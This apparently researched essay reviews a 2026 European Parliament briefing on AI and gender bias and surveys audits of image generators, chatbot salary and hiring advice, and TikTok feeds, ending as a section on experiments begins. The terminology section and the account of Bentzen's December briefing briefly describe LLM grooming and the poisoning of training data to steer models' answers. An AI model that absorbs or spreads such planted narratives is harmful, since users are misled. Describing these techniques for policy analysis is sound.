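# The European Parliament briefing on AI and gender bias in the information space

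## What the briefing says and the terms it uses

*Women in an artificially enhanced information space* is a briefing on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects women online. Naja Bentzen, a policy analyst, wrote it for the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2026), which prepares background research for members of the European Parliament. Bentzen starts from the premise that the fast rollout of AI is already harming gender equality around the world. The briefing focuses on harm in the information space, meaning all the places where people find, make and share information, including news, search, social media and chatbots.

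In the summary, Bentzen argues that AI amplifies gender bias in the information space. It also helps people manipulate others' behaviour, run global influence campaigns and produce sexual images of people without their consent, mainly harming women and children. Such pressure can deter women from taking part in democratic life. AI often speeds up the reversal of gains women had already made.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) lists Bentzen's briefing as last updated on 29 October 2026, four days before the start of Parliament's Gender Equality Week (2 to 8 November), whose theme was women's leadership. The EPRS *Topical Digest* (2026), a reading list Verena Kern compiled for the week, has the same date.

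### What kind of document it is

An EPRS briefing organises other people's published work for busy readers. EPRS estimates that this one takes 26 minutes to read. Briefing authors do not normally run experiments or collect data, so a figure in a briefing is only as reliable as the report it came from. In a disclaimer on another publication from the same year, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the text as background material for members and staff and makes the authors solely responsible for the content.

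Quoting the briefing as the view of the European Parliament would therefore be a mistake. Parliament takes positions through resolutions, which its members vote on, whereas they do not vote on briefings. In November 2025, for instance, members adopted the European Parliament's *Gender Equality Strategy 2025* (2025), a resolution on gender equality policy. The Committee on Women's Rights and Gender Equality had put forward the motion for it about three weeks earlier, in the European Parliament's *Report on the Gender Equality Strategy 2025* (2025), with Marko Vešligaj as the member in charge.

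Readers could easily confuse the briefing with a study that Parliament published on 4 November 2026, six days after the briefing's last update, at the request of the women's rights committee. Πιτσιλλούδης (2026), in *Μελέτη του ΕΚ καταγράφει έμφυλες προκαταλήψεις της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, summarised the study's message for the Cyprus News Agency: AI can reproduce and reinforce existing inequalities between women and men in employment, public and private services, health and social media. Of those fields, only social media clearly falls within the information space.

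Studies also reach publication by a different route. A committee asks for a study, and one of Parliament's policy departments commissions it, as with the European Parliament (2020) study of women in technology and the digital economy. By mid-November 2026, Parliament's research site featured a page titled *Gender bias and artificial intelligence*, probably to present the new committee study. A claim about AI in recruitment or health care that circulates as "Parliament's findings" is more likely to come from that study than from Bentzen.

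### The vocabulary

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from huge collections of text and use them to predict a response. In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Bentzen (2025) cautions that the technology has no desires and therefore no intent to deceive, so any such intent must come from people.

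Bentzen uses the EU's definition of disinformation, which is verifiably false or misleading information that somebody creates and spreads for economic gain or to deliberately deceive the public. In the slides for a May 2026 talk, the European Parliament's *Women in an AI-enhanced infosphere* (2026), Bentzen traced the wording to a 2018 EU action plan. The definition leaves out a lot of biased output. If a chatbot writes every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, the resulting stereotype contains no factual claim to check and can arise without anyone intending to mislead.

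Gendered disinformation attacks people through their gender, usually to discredit or silence women. Bentzen treats it both as a political strategy and as a form of online violence against women and gender-diverse people. The European Digital Media Observatory, which hosted the May talk as part of a training session, reported an objection to the language of violence from another speaker, Lucina Di Meco, co-founder of the initiative #ShePersisted (EDMO, 2026). Di Meco considers "technology-facilitated gender-based violence" too narrow a label because it directs attention to individual perpetrators and away from the platforms and algorithms that spread the abuse, and speaks of gendered information warfare instead. The choice of term affects what researchers look for, since the language of violence leads them to count victims and ask what happened to them, while the language of warfare leads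 them to look for coordination, money and amplification.

The EU uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) for campaigns with foreign involvement. The official definition describes a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour, by states, non-state actors or their proxies, that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The content does not have to be false, so a foreign government that used a network of fake accounts to spread a true but embarrassing story about a woman minister could fall under the definition. A newer technique of this kind is LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it and repeat it to their users.

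A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio clip or video that falsely appears to show a real person or event. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or fabricated sexual images of a person that somebody makes or shares without that person's consent. The two categories overlap, but NCII also includes stolen private photographs, and deepfakes also include non-sexual material such as a faked recording of a party leader talking about election fraud. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an audit of sexual deepfakes of members of the European Parliament, calls the overlap AI-generated NCII and notes that most people call it deepfake pornography. Such an image can do serious harm even if its maker openly advertises it as fake and deceives no one, so counting these images does not measure disinformation.

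The phrase "malign creativity" appears in the summary without explanation. It predates the current wave of generative AI. Nina Jankowicz and colleagues at the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, used it in the title of a 2021 report on the online abuse of women. They meant the coded language, memes and other tricks that abusers use to get past social media moderators. Bentzen stretches it to cover behavioural manipulation, global influence campaigns and the production of NCII. In that sense it is a broad heading for inventive misuse, and instances of it would be hard to count.

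### How Bentzen's argument developed

Bentzen had been writing about online manipulation for some time before making women the main subject. *Online information manipulation and information integrity* (Bentzen, 2024) opens with the authoritarian states and non-state groups that try to manipulate open societies' information systems, and the technology companies whose services those systems depend on.

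By December 2025, gender had its own subsection in the briefing on generative AI. Bentzen wrote that deepfake technology had been a key medium for abuse of women since its launch, and that the abuse could deter women from speaking out or running for office. The numbers came largely from a 2023 report on the state of deepfakes by the company Security Hero. Deepfake videos online had increased by 550% between 2019 and 2023, and 98% of them were non-consensual pornography. Women made up 99% of the people targeted by such material. These figures were already two years old when Bentzen used them, and the May 2026 slides also include a chart from the same report. Newer counts deserve more weight, given how much image generators have changed since 2023.

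In the December briefing, Bentzen wrote that generative AI appears more likely to amplify existing dynamics than to create new ones, and that humans remain the main drivers. This is the most useful point in that briefing for judging the later one, though Bentzen credited it to "some research" and it was not settled. LLMs can reproduce existing prejudices without creating new ones because developers train them partly on online political discussion, which contains stereotypes about people and groups. The model learns these stereotypes along with the grammar, and the applications that companies build on it can inherit them.

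Bentzen also described how people can deliberately make matters worse by polluting the training data with narratives they want repeated, feeding in falsehoods through their prompts, or manipulating the algorithms that balance a model's answers. The briefing then discussed laws that might help, including the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines.

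Three months later, Bentzen (2026) devoted a whole briefing to women, *Women in the age of AI-enabled disinformation*. It came out on 4 March, on the eve of a meeting between members of the European and national parliaments about stereotypes, disinformation and violence in the digital age. Parliament had already issued separate background material for that meeting, the European Parliament's *Women’s rights and democracy* (2026), and it held a seminar for journalists on the same day, with a press kit on digital violence against women, the European Parliament's *International Women Day*. Bentzen added a political motive, arguing that authoritarian regimes have strategic reasons to suppress women and use gendered disinformation to undermine women who lead the opposition. Bentzen was still fairly cautious, describing new digital technologies as a "mixed blessing" for women and writing that AI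 tools "appear" to make the information environment more hostile.

At the training session on 27 May, Bentzen again described generative AI as an accelerator and amplifier of existing disinformation dynamics. The talk also introduced the idea of engineered bias, which was not in the summary of the March briefing. According to EDMO's report of the talk, gender bias or "anti-woke" bias in a model can be deliberate, and Russia, China and Iran are learning to fill gaps in LLM training data to steer the models' answers. In the December briefing, by contrast, the bias enters from ordinary conversation. Testing a chatbot's answers can show that they are biased against women, but not whether anyone intended it.

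Bentzen's slides from May also list nine references, which give an idea of the literature behind the argument. Two are Bentzen's own briefings, and most of the rest come from institutions that work on security and foreign interference, such as the EU's diplomatic service, NATO and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Judging by their titles, none is a test of gender bias in an AI system. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers who want to know whether chatbots and image generators amplify bias have to look elsewhere for measurements.

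The October summary is much less cautious than the March one. It says that AI "is already amplifying" gender bias and that the bad consequences of the rollout are "already materialising". Children now appear alongside women as the main victims. The people under attack, mostly opposition leaders in March, now also include journalists, experts, human rights defenders and public officials. Bentzen adds that gendered disinformation is now considered a security threat. The passage on equality as a fundamental right in the EU and on the EU's digital rules is almost word for word the same as in March.

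This doesn't reverse the December judgement on bias, because amplifying bias is different from creating it. But Bentzen now writes that AI is "enabling" as well as facilitating abuse and manipulation. That is in tension with the earlier judgement, because "enabling" suggests that some of this abuse and manipulation would not have happened without AI.

### Four claims and what would test them

The summary contains four claims that evidence could support or undermine, and they are not equally easy to test.

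Bentzen's claim that AI amplifies gender bias is the most measurable. An AI system amplifies bias when its output is more skewed by gender than the reference the researcher compares it with. If women are 40% of a country's doctors, an image generator that shows women in 40% of its pictures of doctors has only reproduced the imbalance. Researchers test for amplification with audits, in which they give a system controlled inputs and record its output. Audits would support the claim if they found a skew beyond the reference in many systems and many kinds of question, including in models that people use today. Results at or below the reference would count against it, and so would a skew that favours women. The result can depend on the choice of reference, since the same pictures may exaggerate the imbalance in the workforce and understate the one in the training data. Because the claim is about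 the information space rather than models in a laboratory, it also matters whether people see the skewed output and change their minds or behaviour as a result.

In the summary, Bentzen lists manipulation, influence campaigns and NCII, then adds that they are "primarily harming women and children". The phrase could apply to all three or only to NCII. The claim is plausible for NCII, and researchers can check it by counting who appears in the images, though they would also need to record age to learn anything about children. It is much less obvious for influence campaigns. Several of the best-known cases in Bentzen's December briefing feature men, such as the fake video in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to order Ukrainians to surrender. Supporting evidence would be a record of campaigns in which AI-made material about women played a real part, together with some sign that women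 are harmed more than men.

Judging what AI contributes requires comparing a campaign or act of abuse that uses AI with the same one without it. Bentzen acknowledged in December that "cheap fakes", made with conventional editing tools, still outnumbered deepfakes in the 2024 elections. AI is facilitating at most if older methods work as well, but "enabling" is a fair word if people can now produce without skill or money what once required both.

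Bentzen is careful about democratic participation, writing that the pressures "can hamper" it and that sexualised attacks aim to discredit women in public roles and deter them from taking part. These claims concern possible effects and intentions, so they don't establish that participation has fallen. Showing that would take evidence that women who faced such attacks withdrew from candidacies, left office early or posted less, and did so more than comparable men. Stable or rising numbers of women candidates would count against a broad effect, though some individuals could still have given up. Surveys in which women say they are thinking of leaving politics would be weaker evidence of a fall, since many people who think about leaving stay.

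Bentzen writes that women in visible roles face "higher volumes" of sexualised attacks, but the summary does not specify whether that means higher than men in the same roles or higher than women out of the public eye. The distinction matters when interpreting a study presented at the May training session by Domenico Cangemi, who applies data science to disinformation at an Italian university laboratory. The study covered about 775,000 comments on posts by 38 Italian women politicians in 2025. Belittling language was more common than sexist language, and the hate speech reached women across the political spectrum. According to the EDMO account, this shows that gender, not political affiliation, is the primary source of vulnerability. Because the sample contains only women, it can show that party offers little protection, but not that women receive more abuse than their male colleagues. The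 study also does not separate comments that AI wrote or promoted from the rest.

Bentzen's claim that AI often accelerates the reversal of earlier gains requires the strongest evidence. Supporting it would take an indicator that was improving and then began to fall, such as the share of women in a parliament or public support for equality. The fall would have to become steeper once AI was in wide use, and preferably steepest where people use it most. Because the claim is that this happens "often", the pattern would have to appear in a good number of cases. An indicator that is still rising would count against the claim, and so would a decline that began before generative AI and continued at the same pace. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so the "after" period in any before-and-after comparison is about four years, and many parliaments will have held just one election in that time.

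Bentzen wrote in March that the backlash against women's rights went "hand in hand" with a global wave of autocratisation, and in October that AI-driven pressures go hand in hand with the backlash. The March account offers a rival explanation, since governments can restrict women's rights without language models. If the losses in women's rights are just as steep in countries where few people use AI, politics explains them better than the technology does.

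## Audits of chatbots, image generators and recommendation feeds

The audits of 2025 and 2026 only partly support Bentzen's claim that AI amplifies gender bias. Most image generators draw too few women, though a few come close to women's actual share of the workforce. Chatbots suggest lower salary targets to women than to equally qualified men, but most recent language models slightly favour women when they screen job applications.

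### How an audit works

The basic design of these audits comes from labour economics. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés and varied the names. Names that sounded white drew 50% more callbacks than names that sounded Black. Since the résumés were otherwise equivalent, the names must have caused the gap.

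An audit of a chatbot puts a language model in the place of an employer or anyone else whose judgement matters. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) applied this method to career advice. The researchers described a professional preparing to negotiate a job offer and kept the occupation, qualifications and context the same for men and women. In one experiment the imaginary user stated a gender, and in the other only a first name and pronouns indicated it. The researchers sent 86,000 separate queries, extracted the recommended salary and other terms from the answers, and compared them by gender.

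Chatbot audits need many queries because chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. TNW (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model suggested a target salary of $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man when the prompts differed by only two letters. One pair of answers can't show how much of the $120,000 difference comes from gender and how much from chance. Over thousands of queries, chance differences mostly cancel out.

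Researchers can also reduce the randomness in a model's answers and vary the material they give it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 real US job advertisements and created pairs of applicants with identical education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. They asked each model whether each applicant should get a phone interview, yes or no. The measure of bias depends on the pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, approved only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and only the woman in 827, a gap of 1.9 percentage points in favour of men.

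Image audits usually don't use pairs. The researcher asks for "a photo of a surgeon", without specifying gender, and counts how many of the surgeons look like women. That number means little on its own, so the researcher compares it with an outside reference such as workforce statistics. Software often does the counting, which adds some error. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used a face-analysis program to classify 8,000 images, and when one of the researchers checked 50 images by hand, 48 of the labels matched. Such programs classify every face as a man or a woman by appearance alone.

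### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

Suppose that women's share in the reference is p and their share in the output is q. Then

amplification = (q − p) × sign(p − 0.5)

The last term is +1 if women are the majority in the reference and −1 if they are the minority. The result is positive when the output increases the existing imbalance, zero when it reproduces the imbalance exactly, and negative when it reduces or reverses it.

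An image generator might draw doctors as women 30% of the time in a country where 40% of doctors are women. The difference q − p is then −10 points, and because women are the minority, the amplification is +10 points. If only 25% of the doctors in the generator's training images were women, q − p relative to those images is +5 points and the amplification is −5 points, so the same pictures reduce the imbalance.

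A finding that an image generator "reproduces" bias calls for a different remedy from a finding that it "amplifies" bias. If the generator reproduces the skew in its training images, more balanced images should help. If its output shows a smaller share of women than its training images do, the training method or the way outputs are selected is adding to the skew, and better data may not be enough. Bentzen's claim is about the information space, so the more relevant comparison is usually with the real world, or with the news and pictures people would see without AI.

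The formula has two weaknesses. When women are exactly half of the reference, the last term is zero, so the result is zero however lopsided the output is. When a generator depicts a mostly female occupation as mostly male, the formula gives a large negative number, which could be misread as progress. Both problems occur in the image audits.

Paired audits such as Born's measure how far a system departs from equal treatment, so they don't fit the formula. They can show that a model's answers depend on gender, but a researcher would also have to know how large the gap is among human employers or advisers to call that amplification.

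### How the skew gets in

Most of the gender bias probably starts in the training data. *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a study of how language models divide up parental duties, cites a UNESCO report which found that language models linked women with home, family and children, and men with business, income and careers. Simpler systems picked up stereotypes in the same way. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites an Amazon program that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". The case became public in 2018.

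A model can also be more skewed than its training data, which is amplification in the strict sense. If 60% of the people in a set of kitchen photographs are women, a program that has to guess the gender of a person it can't see clearly will make the fewest mistakes by guessing "woman" every time, which turns 60% into 100%. Real systems are rarely that crude, but researchers have measured the effect. According to the University of Virginia, pictures of cooking in one public photo collection were 33% more likely to show women than men, and the figure rose to 68% after a model had processed them.

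Developers later collect human feedback by asking people to rate a model's answers, then train it to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters can pass on their own stereotypes. They can also reward answers that seem careful about discrimination, which might push a model past neutrality into favouring women. Born and colleagues can't tell which stage produced the gaps they found, and outside auditors usually can't either, because they can only test the finished product.

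Recommendation feeds have a different source of skew. They rank posts by what a user seems likely to watch, like or share, so small differences in behaviour can grow into large differences in what people see. If some young men linger on videos that mock women, the feed will show them more of these videos, even if nobody intended it to.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's advertising system broke equal-treatment law, according to Cleareye.ie. In 2023, the system showed receptionist vacancies to women in 97% of cases and mechanic vacancies to men in 96%. In the US, 90% of receptionists are women and 96% of mechanics are men. Compared with those figures, the receptionist ads would amplify the imbalance by seven percentage points and the mechanic ads would only reproduce it, though a proper test would need Dutch workforce data.

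Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) adds that biased output can end up in the training data of later models.

### Image generators

Gupta and Brown asked four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download, for pictures of 20 occupations. They used five gender-neutral wordings and generated 100 images of each occupation with each version. Men appeared in 76% of the 8,000 pictures. The most extreme results included programmers (97 to 100% men, depending on the version) and firefighters (94 to 100%).

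The researchers classed ten of the occupations as historically male. Women hold about 20% of these jobs in the US on average, but the study's figures imply that they appear in only about 4 to 6% of the pictures. The pictures therefore amplify the imbalance by roughly 13 to 17 percentage points, which is good evidence for Bentzen's claim, at least for these models. The most striking case is scientists, where women make up 48% in the US statistics but between 1% and 18% in the pictures. The 48% covers fields as different as physics and psychology, so some of the gap may depend on what kind of scientist the model draws.

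The study's measure is misleading for jobs that women dominate. Gupta and Brown subtract the workforce share from the output share without the sign term, so they count every shortage of women as amplification. In the US, 92% of hair stylists are women, but one version, SDXL, drew women 31% of the time. The resulting "amplification gap" of −61 points is one of the worst in the study. By the formula above, −61 means that the model worked against the stereotype of the female hairdresser. Neither label fits well, because the generator replaced a large female majority with a male one. The problem looks more like drawing men by default than exaggerating a stereotype.

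*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) covered more companies with far fewer images. Each of the 13 commercial generators, including Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1, received the same 75 prompts once, and together they produced 965 images.

| Kind of profession | Women among US workers | Women in the images | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
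| Stereotypically male | 19% | 7% | +12 points |
| Stereotypically female | 83% | 78% | −5.5 points |
| Neither | 50% | 32% | Unreliable near 50% |

Contreras concludes that the models amplify occupational stereotypes. These averages support that only for male-dominated professions. In female-dominated ones, the generators drew a slightly higher share of men than the workforce has. The last row shows why the formula fails when the workforce is close to evenly split. Women are 50.2% of that group's workers in the US data and 47.3% in the global data, so the same images count as an 18.5-point reduction with the US data and a 15.6-point amplification with the global data. The plain difference between the share of women in the images and in the workforce is more useful here, and it again points to a preference for men when the profession doesn't suggest a gender.

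The generators varied a lot, with men appearing in 73% of the pictures from Recraft V3 and 47% of those from Runway's Gen-4. Contreras found that the best performer reduced stereotypes overall. The sample was small, at 75 pictures per model, and Contreras works for Aymara, the company whose tool wrote the prompts and scored the images. Still, the tool's scores matched a human rater's on 135 of 140 images, and the differences between models suggest that developers have some control over the outcome.

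*The Digital Mirror* (2025), which compared generated pictures of occupations with Finnish workforce data, also found a large difference between two generators. Women appeared in 48% of Ideogram's pictures of gender-balanced occupations and in 3% of DALL·E 3's. Even for occupations in which more than 90% of workers are women, fewer than half of DALL·E 3's pictures showed a woman. Ideogram's results fell within the real distribution in all five groups of occupations, so it reproduced the workforce's gender imbalance without amplifying it.

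But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E 3 consistently favoured women in some of the 30 professions tested, with 50 images generated for each. The two studies used different prompts and professions, and OpenAI may have changed the system between them. Whatever the cause, a single audit of a commercial image generator is weak evidence of how it generally behaves.

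Newer Stable Diffusion models do not always show less gender bias. The share of men was 77% in the first two versions that Gupta and Brown tested, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in SD 3 Medium. But SD 3 Medium drew 98% of pilots as men, more than the earlier versions did. All four models date from 2024 or before, so these results may not apply to the generators most people use now.

### Salary advice, letters and résumés

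Born and colleagues ran the most recent large audit of text. Their first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests for negotiation advice from marketing managers, IT managers and management consultants aged 35 or 45. Stating that the user was a man raised the recommended salary by $2,408 on average. The second experiment put 80,000 queries to four models and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. All four recommended higher salaries to men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). The average gap of $5,820 is not very informative because the models varied so widely, and the researchers put more weight on the direction of the gap.

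The models also suggested that women and men negotiate for different things. In the open-ended advice, 80% of the mentions of childcare support went to women and 89% of the mentions of client engagement went to men. In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 employment terms by importance. The odds that remote work or parental leave ranked higher were more than twice as great for women, while stock options and relocation help ranked higher for men. The prompts contained nothing about children or family. A woman who gets this advice cannot easily notice the bias, because each suggestion is reasonable by itself and she doesn't see the advice a man with the same career would get.

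To check whether the pattern followed stereotypes, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. This correlation is strong evidence that the models reproduce a common view of men's and women's roles, but it doesn't show that they exaggerate that view.

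Born and colleagues also consider a more charitable reading, that women may on average care more about flexible work and the models may simply have learned this. They reply that using a group average to advise someone who has expressed no preference is still discrimination, even if the average is accurate. That seems right ethically. Whether the advice also amplifies the difference depends on what real men and women ask for in negotiations. The audit lacks this baseline, which a survey would provide. It covered US jobs, English prompts and stereotypically white names.

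An audit of older models also found lower pay offers for women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) gave seven models from 2023 and 2024 the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns and asked what pay they would offer. All except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less on average. The largest gap was in Mistral's offers for consulting jobs, where women got 89 cents for each dollar offered to men. Across all industries, Mistral's gap was under 3 cents. American women working full-time earn 84 cents for each dollar men earn, a wider gap than any of the models showed. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the national gap also reflects differences in jobs and experience, which the identical résumés rule out.

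Gender differences are smaller in other written text. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* examined letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. The letters for men and women were about the same length and similar on broad measures of language. They differed in a few categories, such as pronouns and words about communication, but it is unclear whether anyone reading applications would notice.

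Audits of age bias have a clear baseline because census data show no systematic age difference between men and women in the US workforce. Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan nevertheless found that women appeared younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories in online images, videos and language models, as Walsh reported for the University of California. The difference was largest for high-status, well-paid occupations. When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés, it made the women younger and less experienced than the men, and when it rated résumés, it scored older men higher. The age gap in the résumés it wrote does not match the workforce, but ChatGPT may only be reproducing a distortion already present on the internet.

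### Audits that find models favouring women

The hiring audits, by contrast, mostly found that models favoured women. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models on gender, and only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men. Of the other twelve, all released in 2024 or later, ten gave women a positive answer more often, by margins ranging from 0.2 percentage points to 5.8 for Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gap. The smallest of the ten gaps is no longer significant under a stricter statistical test.

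Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested whether the bias was limited to Western résumés. They converted 60 of them into the standard Japanese format, added 12 pairs of Japanese names and had five models score the candidates. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Four of the models favoured women significantly, and the fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, also favoured them, but not significantly. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect. Japan has one of the widest gender gaps in corporate leadership among rich countries, so the models were not reproducing the country's hiring patterns.

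Hoffstedde and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with similar results. In one, seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. In the other, David Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found a preference for women in nearly all of them. Rozado suggests that developers overcorrect when they use human feedback to train models not to discriminate against women. Gao and colleagues propose a similar explanation, partly because the models that favour women also tend to favour Black applicants. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it directly by comparing a model before and after this training.

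These findings count against a simple version of Bentzen's claim, but a man who loses an interview because of his name has still been treated unfairly. The gaps are mostly small, but a fraction of a point can decide who makes a shortlist when many applicants have similar scores. Although screening software lies outside the information space as Bentzen uses the term, the results matter here because the same models answer people's questions as chatbots.

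Several models appear in more than one audit, and they don't show a consistent lean.

| Model | Salary target (Born and colleagues) | Phone interview (Gao and colleagues) | Score for a Japanese résumé (Hoffstedde and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Higher for men | Not tested | Higher for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Higher for men | No gap | Higher for women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Higher for men | Yes more often for women | No significant gap |
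| GPT-5.4-mini | Higher for men | No gap | Not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Flash favours men, women or neither depending on what the researcher asks. The task seems to matter a great deal, and Gerszberg and colleagues provide the best evidence for this because they kept the résumés and models the same. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men and rated women's qualifications higher, yet most offered women less money. One possible reason is that developers train models to avoid textbook cases of discrimination, which a yes-or-no hiring decision resembles, while a salary figure leaves more room for old associations between men and high pay.

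The wording of prompts also affects results. Gerszberg and colleagues found that models became up to 40% less likely to hire anyone when they had to give reasons. Gupta and Brown tested the image generators with five gender-neutral prompts. For the same occupation, the share of men in the pictures typically varied by 10 to 13 percentage points (one standard deviation) between prompts.

The third explanation, the age of the model, is less secure than it looks. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between 2023 and 2024, but the only 2023 model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo. A study that Hoffstedde and colleagues cite found GPT-3.5 biased against men in every industry it tested. Both results could be correct, since OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, but the task and the wording could also explain more than the model's year does.

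### Two figures that measure something else

In June 2026, UN News' *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals* reported a warning from UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, and supported it with a study of 133 AI systems, 44% of which showed gender bias. This figure is often repeated in the debate and can be misread as meaning that nearly half of all AI systems are biased against women. Vic Womens Trust's *Gender and AI* (2026), an Australian research summary, repeats it, citing UN News.

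In *When Good Algorithms Go Sexist* (2021), Smith and Rustagi, two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, describe their list of about 133 AI systems publicly known to be biased. Of these, 59 (44%) showed gender bias, and 34 showed both gender and racial bias. Because the list includes only systems already reported as biased, the 44% does not measure how common gender bias is among AI systems in general.

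The cases are also old, running from 1988 to early 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. The examples in SSIR, the magazine that published the article, include credit scoring, hiring software, voice recognition in cars, facial analysis, translation and medical tools. Only about 28% of the gender-biased systems were classed as reinforcing stereotypes, the category closest to Bentzen's concern. The collection is a reasonable catalogue of what had gone wrong with machine learning by 2021, but it contains no evidence about chatbots or image generators in 2026.

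The other figure comes from the University of Limerick, where researchers had 189 people do office tasks in virtual reality with various AI assistants, then gave them real money to divide between themselves and the assistant. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that "Johanna" received 10.25% less than "Johan" for the same work, although the underlying technology was identical, and that participants saw her as less human. The study is good evidence that people carry gender bias over to machines. It does not measure the machines' own output, although a headline such as Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) could easily suggest that it does.

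Even the human bias may depend on what people see. In a text-only experiment in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people judged an AI manager that was male, female or of no stated gender. Gender had no significant effect on how fair, trustworthy or competent they found it. In the Limerick experiment, Johan and Johanna had bodies and sat next to the participants, which might explain the different result, but that experiment also measured money instead of opinions.

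### Recommendation feeds and test accounts

Feeds are harder to audit than chatbots because there is no prompt to vary. A feed depends on what the user has watched before, so researchers create test accounts, often called sock puppets, which are run by software or a person. The bots in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) simulated an interest in gaming, food or both and watched about 500 videos a day for several days. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) comes closer to the paired design. It cloned accounts after a shared first run, so the copies had the same history and differed only in which feed controls they then used, such as TikTok's "Not Interested" button.

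The best-known audits of misogynist content recommended to young men are from 2024. Kaitlyn Regehr and colleagues, at University College London and the University of Kent, used interviews with young people to build TikTok profiles of typical teenage boys, including one that looked for content about loneliness. Over five days, the share of misogynistic videos among TikTok's suggestions rose from 13% to 56%. At Dublin City University, Catherine Baker, Debbie Ging and Maja Brandt Andreasen set up ten accounts on TikTok and YouTube Shorts. Every male account received anti-feminist or other extremist content within 23 minutes, including those that had not searched for it. After two to three hours of viewing, toxic videos made up about three quarters of the recommendations on both platforms.

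These results show how quickly a feed can change for a viewer who keeps watching, but they are much weaker evidence of what the average young man sees. There were few accounts, and those that reached the highest levels had watched the hostile videos when they appeared, whereas many real users would have scrolled past or switched to something else. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes simulated behaviour as often artificial and less diverse than that of real users. It also found that earlier TikTok audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time, so a figure from 2024 may no longer be accurate.

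Researchers are trying to make the simulated viewers more realistic. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) uses a language model to predict, from a video's description and transcript, whether a user with a given political stance would interact with it. The paper covers polarising topics in general, so misogynistic content aimed at young men would need a separate audit.

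The 2024 figures are also hard to use as a measure of amplification. The rise from 13% to 56% compares a feed with its own starting point, not with the share of misogynist material among all the videos TikTok could have shown. The headline results also lack matched female accounts that watched the same things, so they can't separate the effect of being registered as male from the effect of viewing habits. One audit of TikTok's mobile app, which *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* summarises, found that age influenced content and ads most.

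Data from real users avoid some of these problems. *AutoLike* (2025) cites an analysis of a real-world TikTok dataset in which 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised, with likes and follows having the strongest influence. On that evidence, young men's activity in the app probably shapes their feeds more than the gender on their profiles does. The system could identify which videos keep a young man watching without data on his age or gender.

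## Experiments on people exposed to AI output

Seeing skewed images or writing with a biased assistant changes how people judge men and women, at least for a short time. Most of the effects are modest, and some of the best-known results come from ordinary image search, not generative AI. Other experiments show that AI can shift people's political attitudes without their noticing, but these tested subjects such as the death penalty rather than gender.

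### What random assignment adds

Audits can't show whether biased output affects anyone. Nobody in the salary audit by Born and colleagues negotiated a job offer, and a real user might ignore the advice or ask for more than it suggests. The researchers acknowledge that showing an effect on careers would require evidence of what people do over a long period after getting the advice.

Surveys of users can't establish whether AI output affects people's beliefs either. Suppose that people who often use image generators hold stronger stereotypes about jobs. The images may have strengthened those stereotypes, but people with stronger stereotypes may also choose to use image generators more, or another factor, such as age, may explain both.

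In an experiment, the researcher decides at random who sees the skewed output and who sees something else. With enough participants, the two groups will be similar on average in their age, politics and earlier beliefs, and even in things that nobody measured. The estimated effect is then

effect = average bias in the exposed group − average bias in the comparison group

and a statistical test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap that large.

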